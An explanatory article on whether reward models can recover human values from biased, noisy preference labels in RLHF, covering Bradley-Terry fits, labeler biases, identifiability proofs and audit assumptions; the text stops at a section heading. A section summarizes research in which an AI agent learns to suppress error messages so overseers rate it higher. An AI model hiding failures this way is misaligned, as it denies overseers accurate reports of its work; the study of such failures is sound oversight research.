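# Identifiability checks for inferring human preferences from biased and noisy feedback

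## How human comparisons become a reward model, and what can be confused on the way

An identifiability check tests whether a given kind of data can determine the quantity someone wants to infer from it. The question comes up in AI training because developers cannot fully specify what makes an answer good, so they ask people to compare answers and infer from the comparisons what those people value. But a person may pick an answer for reasons that have little to do with its quality, such as that it came first on the screen, that its length made it look thorough, or that the person was tired and just clicked. If different values, combined with different influences of this kind, would have produced the same choices, no fitting procedure can recover the values from the choices alone.

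### From comparisons to a trained model

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a number for each attempt, and shifts toward whatever scored higher. Usually a designer writes the rule that produces the numbers. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this often goes wrong because success is hard to define formally, and a learner will exploit the loopholes in a rule that only approximates it. RLHF replaces the written rule with one inferred from people's judgments.

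For language models, the method has three stages. In the first, developers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it on example answers so that it responds usefully to requests (supervised fine-tuning). In the second, this model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a labeler (a person, or an AI model standing in for one) says which is better. The recorded choice is called a preference label. The developers use many of these labels to train another model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the third stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise its scores. No person needs to look at those answers, so a mistake in the reward model directly affects the training.

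Summarization was an early success for the method. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), models trained with it wrote better summaries than models ten times larger that had received only supervised training.

A preference label contains less information than its name may suggest. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes interfaces where labelers mark how much better one answer is than another, sometimes on an eight-point scale. Developers commonly reduce this rating to "A" or "B" before training. The preferred answer may also be wrong, only less so than the other.

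### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R(A) and R(B) for the rewards of two answers, meaning how much the labeler values each. The probability that the labeler picks A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (R(A) − R(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a probability and zero to one half. The inverse temperature β sets how reliably a labeler picks the response they value more. At β = 0 the labeler is equally likely to pick either response, and at very high β they almost never make a mistake.

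With a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so about 73 labelers in 100 pick A. Doubling either β or the reward gap raises this to about 88, because only their product enters the formula. For this reason, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain, nobody can estimate β from the comparisons without a calibration reward, meaning items whose value to the labeler is already known. The common practice is to set β to 1 instead of estimating it.

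The logistic curve can be derived from a simple psychological model. The labeler perceives the worth of each answer with some random error and picks the answer that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a particular skewed bell curve), the logistic formula follows exactly. Because the model treats all error as random, it doesn't account for a labeler who consistently leans one way for a bad reason.

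Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to it. If the two answers' scores differ by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the labeler picked the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 when they picked the other. The penalty does not depend on why the labeler picked an answer.

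### Four things in one label

Suppose a user asks what year the Berlin Wall fell. One answer is "1989", and the other gives the same year and adds a paragraph on the weeks before. Both are correct. Suppose also that 73 of 100 labelers prefer the longer answer. A reward model with β set to 1 will then score that answer about one point higher, but it remains unclear what the labelers wanted.

They may have valued the added history, in which case the reward model is right. Or the length itself may have swayed them, because a long answer looks like more work. That would be a judgment bias, a systematic effect on labels from something that should not count. Lambert lists verbosity, sycophancy and excessive weight on how an answer begins among the biases that preference data can pass on to the finished model. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues in which people favored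 assertive answers over factual ones, since facts are hard to judge without outside help. They also cite an older control experiment in which the agent's behavior looked good only from the labelers' camera angle.

A learning bias is a systematic distortion in how a labeler's judgments change with experience. Suppose reviewers sometimes check the labels, and a labeler keeps a running estimate of how often they approve of choosing the longer answer. After each approval, the labeler moves the estimate 30% of the way toward 1, but after each correction, only 10% of the way toward 0. If the reviewers approve half the time, the estimate will hover around 0.75, and the labeler will come to believe that the job calls for long answers even though the feedback was balanced. The labeler is updating by the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a standard model of learning in psychology, with separate rates for good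 and bad news. Applying it to paid labelers borrows from cognitive modeling, the branch of psychology that fits equations to people's choices. In work on reward learning, Kaufmann and colleagues discuss labelers who change as they work because they become familiar with the task, their preferences shift, or they get tired. Such change is not always bias, since a labeler who has learned the task may be more accurate.

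The last factor is response noise, which is variation in choices that has no systematic direction. Some of the 27 who picked the bare "1989" may have misread the question or hit the wrong key.

A labeler model is an explicit equation for how these ingredients together produce a label. A simple one for the Berlin Wall pair replaces the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula with the sum v + b + c, where v is how much more the labelers value the longer answer, b is the effect of its length, and c is the effect of their experience on the job. With β = 1, any values that sum to 1 give a share of 73%. The labelers could value the longer answer more, with v = 1 and b and c both zero, or value the shorter answer more, with v = −0.5, b = 1 and c = 0.5, and their labels would be the same.

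Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, put a bias toward the left-hand option in the same place in their equation. When they simulated people with that bias and fitted a model that left it out, the estimates of β and the learning rate got much worse, partly because fitting a model with no term for a systematic bias tends to attribute the bias to noise.

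The quantity v may not be definite. Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people often construct their preferences when asked about them, so their answers vary with the method of asking. If so, researchers can recover at most what people prefer under stated conditions, and those conditions are part of the result.

### Why more labels cure noise but not a shared bias

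Noise has no direction, so its effect on an average shrinks as labels accumulate. In the example, the standard error of the 73% share is about 4.4 percentage points with a hundred independent labels and 0.44 with ten thousand. Noise pulls the share toward one half but does not change which answer comes out ahead. It also carries information, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. The frequency of slips shows how far apart two answers are, while a labeler who never slipped would reveal only their order.

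Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that the labelers share. If they value the two answers equally and favor one only for its length, the unbiased share would be 50%. With ten thousand labels, the measured share will still settle at 73%, and the developer will be more confident in the wrong number. Biases that point in different directions in different people partly cancel, but most labelers probably share a liking for thorough-looking answers.

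The amount of disagreement isn't enough to tell whether people make mistakes or have different values. In two projects that Kaufmann and colleagues review, people comparing the same answers agreed with each other about 73% of the time (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). If everyone has the same values and picks the better answer with probability 0.84, two people agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%. If instead nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of people want one answer and 16% want the other, the agreement rate is the same.

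### When labels can tell the causes apart

Statisticians call it confounding when two causes move together, so that the data cannot show which was at work. If the longer answer in every pair is also the better explained one, explanation and length are confounded. The two effects then lack structural identifiability: even unlimited data of that kind would not fix them. Add pairs in which the long answer is padded and the short one complete, and they come apart. With only forty such pairs the estimates might still be too loose to use. That is a failure of practical identifiability, which concerns whether the data actually collected fix the quantity closely enough. (Whether an effect of length is itself a bias or a genuine taste is something that choices alone cannot settle.)

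Two checks from cognitive modeling test identifiability before anyone relies on a fit. In parameter recovery, the researcher simulates labels with known values, biases and noise, then checks whether fitting recovers them. In model recovery, the researcher simulates labels from each candidate model, such as one with a length bias and one without, then checks whether model comparison picks the model that produced them.

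A more familiar test is to hold back some labels and see how well the reward model predicts them. High accuracy on this test does not show that the model recovered anyone's values. The held-back labels come from the same people with the same biases, so a model that has learned the bias will predict those labels well. If one reward model gives the extra point for history and another gives it for length, they make identical predictions on pairs like the Berlin Wall one and get the same accuracy. But if reinforcement learning then produces an answer padded with empty sentences, only the second model rewards it.

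Wilson and Collins retell a more extreme example by Palminteri and colleagues. A simulated learner performs a task in which the better option switches partway through, and the researchers compare two models of its choices. In the first, the learner repeats an option after a reward and switches after a failure. In the second, it repeats its recent choices regardless of reward. The second model fits better because the learner's choices come in long runs. Yet when the researchers simulate the task with that model, its choices cannot follow the switch, which is the behavior they wanted to explain. The example shows that a model can predict choices better than its rival and still lack the behavior of interest. Neither model was the true one, so the example does not show that good models predict worse than bad ones, and poor prediction remains a good reason to reject a model.

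### Human and AI labels in late 2026

Leading AI laboratories still collect preference labels from people. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. The card also says that later training aims at the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" as part of the training text.

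OpenAI says in its documentation for GPT-5.5 that the training data include material from users, human trainers and researchers. For a newer model, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions, data made by vendors and synthetic data from the company's own models, but has no separate entry for preference labels. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, summarize what the user wanted, and then rate and critique a set of replies. Under the contractors' guides, replies should be clear, natural and "appropriately warm", and the work is meant to make the chatbot less sycophantic. The ratings therefore reflect the company's instructions as well as the contractors' own tastes, which makes it harder to tell whose values a reward model has learned.

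AI models now do some of the labeling, but Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The Bradley-Terry formula applies to an AI labeler just as it does to a person, but individual quirks are less likely to cancel out, since a million labels from one model all carry that model's biases.

Some newer methods score each answer separately against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *Rubricon* (2026) used automatically generated rubrics as the source of reward when training a model on health questions. Rubric methods can still rely on comparisons. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains both the model that writes the rubrics and the model that applies them on pairwise preference data, aiming to reproduce the human ordering. Bias in those comparisons can carry over into the rubric scores.

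An audit of such a pipeline has to combine labeler models and some results on what comparisons leave undetermined, both from reward learning, with recovery checks from cognitive modeling. The auditor first states the assumptions that cannot come from the labels, then works out in theory which ambiguities remain, and collects labels that can resolve them. The auditor then tests the method, first on simulated labelers whose values are known and then on real labelers. Finally, the auditor corrects for the biases and noise found and judges whether the remaining error would change the trained model.

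## Stating the assumptions that choices cannot supply

Before fitting a labeler model to labels like those in the Berlin Wall example, an auditor has to write down which influences on the labels count as error. The data cannot settle this, however many labels are collected, and the proof takes two lines.

### Any values fit any behavior

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person using a reward R and a planner p. The reward assigns a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner takes a reward and returns a policy, which is a rule for what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) that satisfies p(R) = π. For a labeler, each situation is a pair of answers,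 and the actions are the two possible choices.

Their Theorem 1 holds that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.

Proof: let p be the planner that returns π for every reward.
Then p(R) = π.

Nobody plans by ignoring what they want, but an observer cannot use behavior to reject a planner that does, because that planner predicts the behavior perfectly. More data would not help, since the problem remains even when the observer knows the full policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

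Take a labeler who always picks the long answer over the short one. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for long | Reward for short | What the labeler wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: picks the long answer whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy: picks the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | The long answer |
| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | The short answer |

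A language model trained on the second reward would learn to write long answers, and one trained on the third would learn to write short ones. The anti-greedy planner is absurd as an account of a whole person, but a local version of it is quite ordinary: someone prefers short answers and still picks long ones at work because they look thorough. (The Bradley-Terry formula excludes the anti-greedy labeler only because its users assume that β is positive.)

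A wrong guess can lead to high regret, which is the gap between what the best policy would earn under the true reward and what the chosen policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy an AI system follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible. Every reward fits the person's behavior, so the observer cannot rule that one out. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the system must write one answer, long or short. If it writes the long one, the person may value that at −1 and the short one at 1, which gives the maximum regret of 2. Tossing a coin lowers the worst-case regret to 1, and no policy does better. The theorem covers only the worst case and does not show how likely the bad reward is.

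### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. A formal version of this rule ranks planner-reward pairs by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this ranking favors the wrong pairs. Applying a planner to a reward takes very little code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy it produces. The three pairs in the table are close to that minimum because each consists of the policy plus a line or two. A pair that people would find reasonable has to contain more, because its planner must specify how far each biased choice departs from what the person wants, and the policy alone does not include that information. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, for example, the last digits of people's social security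 numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine.

How much of this holds depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the string "0" stands for the true planner-reward pair and every other pair takes pages to write. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" therefore considers only languages in which a few basic operations, such as flipping the signs of planner and reward together, add at most c bits. It leaves how small c should be to intuition. In such a language, the three degenerate pairs are provably within c bits of the shortest pair. The paper conjectures that the reasonable pair is much longer and supports this with informal arguments.

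The conjecture could be false. The shortest program for a person's behavior might compute what the person wants and then plan for it badly. The true pair would then be about as short as any, and the degenerate pairs, which contain the behavior, would be slightly longer. But flipping both signs in the true pair would still give a pair within c bits of its length. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so even a ten-bit gap gives odds of about a thousand to one. The choice of programming language can determine which of these two pairs is shorter, so length is a poor basis for deciding whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

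### What researchers assume instead

The usual response is to restrict the planner to a plausible family, such as people who choose well apart from random slips, or people who overvalue immediate rewards. This rules out planners whose choices don't depend on what the person wants, but if the family is wrong, the error ends up in the inferred values. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on how large this error can be. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that a wrong model of behavior almost always leads to wrong rewards. Hong and colleagues (2023) showed that when actions vary continuously, arbitrarily small errors in the model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

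Choices alone may not identify a user's bias, even within a small and sensible family of models. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from each success or failure. A biased user misperceives outcomes at fixed rates. Suppose one option succeeds 80% of the time and another 50%, and the user correctly registers 90% of successes but also mistakes 30% of failures for successes. The user then experiences success rates of 78% and 60%, and acts exactly like an unbiased user in a world where those are the true rates. Classifiers that saw only the choices did no better than chance at telling such users apart, but an observer who also saw the outcomes could. This seems to be a reason for a labeling company to record which labels its reviewers approved.

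Confirmation bias, which grows with the user's confidence, is easier to expose. If the observer forces an option to fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In one simulated setting, 16 forced failures distinguished biased from unbiased users almost completely, though Biechy and colleagues consider even that far too disruptive for real people.

Another reply is to learn a person's biases on tasks where their goal is known, then use that knowledge to infer their goals on other tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated demonstrators who moved through small mazes toward squares with rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were shortsighted, misjudged risks or gave in to nearby temptations. Each type also had a noisy version. A neural network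 was trained to learn the planner, assuming that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. In one condition, the network trained on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 more. In another, it had no known rewards but began by imitating a perfect planner and then adjusted.

The score is the reward earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum, averaged over all demonstrators:

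| Assumption about the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Plans well, with random noise | 79.7% |
| Plans nearly perfectly; the network learns the departures | 86.4% |
| Has known rewards on some tasks; the network learns the planner | 89.5% |
| None beyond planning the same way in similar tasks | 2.6% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only when the network started from an extra assumption. The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. That version of the network inferred almost worthless rewards, even though it was the best at predicting behavior. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72.4% of a perfect planner's moves, against 63.6% for the version that started as a near-perfect planner.

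Flexibility also lowered the score when the demonstrator was perfect. The network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%, while an exact model of perfect planning scored 98.1%. When the demonstrator was noisy, the exact model's score fell to 8.7%. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for now, a mix of learned and assumed biases is needed.

Schwarzer and colleagues later improved the learning method by dropping the planner and training a network to infer rewards directly from behavior, again using examples with known rewards. Their method comes close to the maximum score on the same maze problems, but it requires new behavior to come from the same distribution as the training examples.

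These experiments used demonstrations, so applying the idea to preference labels is an extrapolation. The known cases would be pairs whose better answer nobody disputes, such as a correct date and an incorrect one. Biases measured on these pairs carry over only if labelers judge disputed pairs the same way. That is doubtful, because a labeler who can check a date has less reason to rely on length than one comparing two essays.

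The last reply starts from the fact that people constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behavior. These normative assumptions, as they call them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For instance, almost everyone would agree that the side of the screen an answer appears on does not make it better. In an audit, this becomes an exclusion assumption, a stated assumption that some factor cannot affect what the labeler values.

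People do not always agree on such assumptions, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently, and an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling problem and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. It is harder to agree on whether length biases people's choices than on whether screen position does, and warmth of tone is probably harder still.

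### What the labeler believed

An unbiased labeler with sound values can still give a misleading label if they are wrong about what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze labelers who see only part of an AI system's behavior. They keep the Bradley-Terry formula but replace the value of each outcome with its expected value given what the labeler saw.

In the main example, an AI agent installs software and the labeler sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a reported failure is worth −2, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0. A labeler who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values it at −0.5, and so prefers it to a log that shows an error. Training on such labels teaches the agent to hide errors. The labeler would prefer the log that shows the error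 only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 40%.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the agent looks better to the labeler by making them overestimate it more. Too much suspicion leads to the opposite failure, overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to prove that it did its job, for example by filling the log with detail that the labeler would rather not read. They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if what the labeler sees is a fixed function of what happened, and training on the labels produces a policy that is not truly optimal but looks better than the truly optimal one.

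Knowing the labeler's beliefs helps, but it is not always enough to infer their values. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the labels reveal only an average of the two outcomes' values, weighted by how likely the labeler thinks each is. In four tests with a simulated labeler, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the labeler's beliefs found it in three. The paper attributes one of those three successes to luck. It also proves that when no such ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

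Nobody can write down a labeler's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modeling beliefs about a few features instead, such as whether a robot hand grasped the ball. If the labeler approved because they thought it had, the approval should count toward grasping the ball, not toward holding the hand in front of the camera. The framework also covers labelers who see everything but cannot judge it, such as one checking a difficult proof. So far the proposal is purely theoretical.

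Labels may also depend on how capable people think an AI system is. A road along a cliff is the best route for a skilled driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver, so someone who votes for the detour may be cautious or may just think the car drives badly. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. They randomly assigned 259 participants to watch a simulated self-driving car drive well, watch it drift across lanes and crash, or watch no such video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for error.

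After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the probability that the person who saw the crash has the more cautious average is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other person does. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

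The result is only suggestive. The analysis excluded 113 participants after quality checks and used only answers given with extreme confidence. Since the videos could have changed which answers people were confident about, the confidence filter may have selected different kinds of answers in each group. A crash might also make people cautious about driving in general, although participants' written comments about the car's skills became more negative.

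Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labelers representative samples of what the current system does. Their simulations only partly support this. When half of an agent's moves were random, labels made by assuming the right amount of noise gave better results than labels made by assuming a perfect agent, but when a tenth were random, the reverse was true.

### The assumptions in writing

An audit of the Berlin Wall labels could start from a statement like the one below, which adapts the assumptions above to preference labels. The statement is a proposal, not established practice in reward learning.

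- The quantity of interest is which answer the labelers would want for someone who asked only for the year, given that they had read both answers and knew the facts. If the company's instructions tell them what to prefer, the audit measures agreement with the instructions.
- Labelers pick the answer they value more at least slightly more often than the other one, once biases are set aside.
- Screen position cannot affect value.
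- Extra history can affect value. Extra words that add no information cannot.
- A change in judgment after reviewers' feedback counts as a learning bias, unless it also makes the labeler more accurate on pairs with an undisputed answer.
- Labelers use length in the same way on undisputed pairs as on disputed ones.
- Labelers saw both answers in full. Unless they looked up the added history, the label reflects what they believed about its accuracy.

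The fourth assumption is the most open to dispute, and it can reverse the result. Suppose padded answers later show that length alone adds 1.2 to the labelers' score for the longer answer, and experience adds nothing. An auditor who counts length as error subtracts the 1.2 from the total of 1, gets −0.2 and concludes that the labelers slightly prefer the short answer. An auditor who counts length as a matter of taste leaves the total at 1 and concludes that they prefer the long one. The labels fit both conclusions equally well, so the statement should also record who decided how to count length, and why.

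## Finding on paper what a labeler model leaves undetermined

Once the assumptions are written down, an auditor can work out what the labels could determine before anyone collects them. The auditor writes out the probability that the labeler model assigns to every possible label, then looks for symmetries, which are changes to the unknowns that leave all of these probabilities the same. Two sets of values connected by a symmetry fit any dataset equally well, so more labels of the same kind cannot help the auditor choose between them.

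Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate β, or reliability, for each labeler. The unknowns are these reliabilities and the reward r of each answer. For labeler s and answers i and j,

P(i over j) = σ(β_s · (r_i − r_j))

Here σ is the logistic function, and its argument is the log-odds of the choice. The likelihood of a dataset is the product of these probabilities, one for each recorded label. A change that leaves every log-odds the same therefore doesn't affect the likelihood.

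Counting the unknowns can show early on that the labels cannot determine them all. With three answers and two labelers, the model has five unknowns. It predicts six log-odds, because each labeler can compare three pairs, but only three of the six can vary freely. A labeler's log-odds for A over C is the sum of their log-odds for A over B and for B over C, and one labeler's log-odds are all the same multiple of the other's. Three numbers cannot determine five unknowns, so there must be two independent ways to change the unknowns without changing the probability of any label.

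### Shift, scale and sign

Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change how often labelers pick each answer. With β = 1, rewards of 2 and 1 give a gap of 1, and labelers pick the better answer 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same gap and the same 73%. Shejole and colleagues fix the constant by setting the average reward to zero. This is a normalization, a convention for picking one of many equivalent solutions without assuming anything about the labelers.

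Real preference data usually leave many such constants undetermined. Labelers compare answers to the same prompt, so no label connects the scores for the Berlin Wall question with the scores for a poem request, and each prompt has its own constant. If a reward model scores a history answer 4 and a poem 2, the labels don't support the conclusion that the history answer is better. The difference in scores comes from how the network generalizes. To put all answers on one scale, an auditor needs a chain of comparisons that connects them.

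The other way to change the parameters without changing the predictions is to multiply all rewards by some number c and divide every β by c. A reward gap of 2 with β = 0.5 and a gap of 1 with β = 1 both give a log-odds of 1, which is a 73% chance of picking the better answer. Comparing several labelers determines only the ratios of their β values. If one labeler picks the better of two answers 73% of the time and another picks it 62% of the time, the first has about twice the β of the second, but β values of 1 and 0.5 fit as well as 2 and 1 with the reward gap halved.

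Shejole and colleagues rescale the rewards so that their root mean square is 1 and adjust the reliabilities to compensate. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate the weight a user gives each of several quality scores. They require the weights to sum to 1, which fixes the scale, so they can estimate the noise separately.

Fixing the reward scale once is harmless, but fixing it separately for different groups of prompts adds an assumption about the rewards. Suppose labelers pick the better of two medical answers 88% of the time and the better of two poems 73% of the time. The gap in quality may be twice as large for the medical answers, or the labelers may be twice as reliable about medicine. If the labelers' reliability β can differ between topics, each topic has its own free scale, and rescaling both to the same spread assumes that the gaps are equally large.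 Anchor questions, whose reward gap is already known, could provide a measurement of β for each topic instead.

Some models also allow β to be negative, for a labeler who tends to pick the worse answer out of malice or because they misread the instructions. Suppose A is better than B by 1, two labelers have β = 1 and a third has β = −1. They pick A 73%, 73% and 27% of the time. Now negate everything, so that A is worse than B by 1, the first two labelers are the reversed ones and the third is reliable. The percentages do not change. The labels show that the third labeler disagrees with the others, but not who is reversed. (Counting unknowns does not reveal this symmetry, because it is a jump and not a gradual change.)

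*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves that in a model of this kind, comparisons determine the rewards only up to an added constant and a multiplier, which may be negative. The paper settles the sign by requiring a reliable majority. This seems reasonable when the reversed labelers are careless or hostile, but on a medical question where most people share a misconception and a few know better, it would make the experts look reversed. Knowing for certain which answer is better in a single pair would also settle the sign, provided labelers treat that pair like the others.

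### Features that move together

The next two ambiguities concern what goes into a reward. Suppose labelers value length by 0.3 and are also biased toward it by 0.5. Write q for how much better A is than B in other respects, and let L be 1 if A is the longer answer and −1 if B is. With β = 1 and v and b for the value and the bias,

log-odds of A over B = q + v·L + b·L = q + (v + b)·L

If A is better explained by 0.5 and also longer, the log-odds is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, and 79% of labelers pick it. If every pair in the data is like this one, 0.5 for explanation and 0.8 for length fit as well as 1.3 for explanation and nothing for length. Any two weights that sum to 1.3 fit equally well, which is the confounding described earlier. Shen and colleagues make the general point that comparisons carry no direct information about combinations of features that never vary in the data. A Bayesian fit will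 still return an estimate for such a combination, but it will mostly reflect the analyst's prior assumptions.

Randomizing length solves this problem. When the better explained answer is the shorter one, the log-odds is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and 43% pick it. Averaging 1.3 and −0.3 gives the effect of explanation, 0.5, and halving their difference gives the effect of length, 0.8.

But randomizing does not split the 0.8. If v goes up by some amount and b goes down by the same amount, both percentages stay the same:

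| Value of length (v) | Bias toward length (b) | Better answer is long | Better answer is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 79% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 79% | 43% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 79% | 43% |
| −0.2 | 1.0 | 79% | 43% |

The experiment measures how much length changes people's choices, but it can't separate a preference for length from a bias toward it, because both change choices in the same way. In the last row, the labelers would rather have short answers.

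Comparing labelers does not help much either. Shejole and colleagues describe BARP, a model by Ferrara and colleagues (2024) in which each labeler has a personal bias toward items of some group, added to the reward gap much as b is here. Suppose the group is long answers, and length adds 0.8 to one labeler's log-odds of choosing the long answer and 0.4 to another's. If the two share values, their biases must differ by 0.4. But the biases could be 0.5 and 0.1, or 0.8 and 0.4, because raising the reward of every long answer and lowering every labeler's bias by the same amount leaves the label probabilities unchanged. Knowing that a particular labeler is unbiased would determine the other biases, but the labels alone are not enough to identify that labeler.

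### What an exclusion assumption adds

Screen position leads to the same algebra as length, but the problem is easier. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 and labelers favor the left-hand answer by 0.2. They pick A 67% of the time when it is on the left (log-odds 0.7) and 57% when it is on the right (log-odds 0.3). By showing the pair both ways, the auditor can recover the 0.2. As with length, the labels alone don't determine how much of this is value and how much is bias. But under the exclusion assumption in the auditor's written statement, position has no value, so the whole 0.2 is bias.

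A labeler model can contain an exclusion assumption that nobody has stated. In a model by Bugakova and colleagues (2019), which Shejole and colleagues also describe, a labeler compares the two items with some probability and otherwise reacts to irrelevant features such as screen position or background design. Position appears only in the part of the formula for irrelevant features, so every effect of position counts as bias.

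Applied to length, that formula can solve the earlier problem of separating bias from value, but only because it assumes that quality can outweigh a taste for length but not a bias toward it. Suppose a labeler compares the answers 80% of the time and otherwise picks the longer one. When the short answer is far better, this labeler still picks the long one 20% of the time, whereas a labeler with a moderate taste for length would almost never do so. Clear-cut pairs would therefore tell the two labelers apart. Under the same assumption, however, a labeler who sincerely wanted long answers regardless of quality would count as biased.

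For length, the written statement excludes only words that add no information, so any effect of padding counts as bias. If padding adds 0.5 to the log-odds, and the auditor also assumes that informative length biases people by the same amount, the remaining 0.3 of the 0.8 total is value. An auditor who accepts neither assumption can still report a range, which economists call partial identification. If neither value nor bias is negative, each lies between 0 and 0.8.

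### What noise reveals about the size of a gap

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) applies partial identification to tasks with many steps, such as guiding a robot through a building. Each step has a reward, and labelers compare whole sequences by their total reward, with later rewards discounted. For several kinds of data, Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to the step rewards would be undetectable even with infinitely many labels.

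Noisy comparisons of complete sequences cannot detect potential shaping, which moves reward between steps without changing how the totals compare. Leaving discounting aside, suppose a robot earns 5 extra for entering a room and loses 5 for leaving it. Every route that starts and ends outside has the same total as before. Similarly, if a three-sentence chat answer is worth 2, comparisons of whole answers cannot show whether the first sentence or the last one earned it. Comparisons of complete sequences also cannot reveal rewards for steps the robot can never reach.

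If labelers compare all possible fragments, down to single steps, and β is known, only the rewards of impossible steps remain undetermined. These comparisons also remove the shift symmetry, because some of them compare a step with an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero. A rough equivalent in chat would be asking whether an answer is better than no answer.

These results hold only if the labeler is noisy. Suppose three sequences have total rewards of 3, 2 and 0. A labeler who never makes mistakes always prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, and would do the same if the totals were 100, 1 and 0. A noisy labeler with β = 1 picks the first over the second 73% of the time and the second over the third 88% of the time, so we can infer that the second gap is twice the first. Noiseless comparisons never determine the scale of the rewards, and in some tasks they are consistent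 with any change that preserves the rewards' order and keeps zero at zero.

Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having enough labels to estimate each percentage precisely. The noise model determines how percentages convert to gaps. Under the logistic formula, a pair with 99% agreement has a gap 4.6 times as large as a pair with 73% agreement. If labelers' errors instead follow a normal distribution, as in one of the models that Shejole and colleagues compare, the gap is 3.8 times as large.

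The labels can rule out some wrong noise models. In the example with totals of 3, 2 and 0, the logistic formula implies that labelers pick the first sequence over the third 95% of the time. If they instead slip 12% of the time regardless of the gap, they will pick it only 88% of the time, and the formula's error will be easy to detect. But a bell-curve model fitted to the rates of 73% and 88% for the other two pairs predicts 96%, and it would take a lot of labels to distinguish that from 95%.

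### Labelers who judge decisions instead of totals

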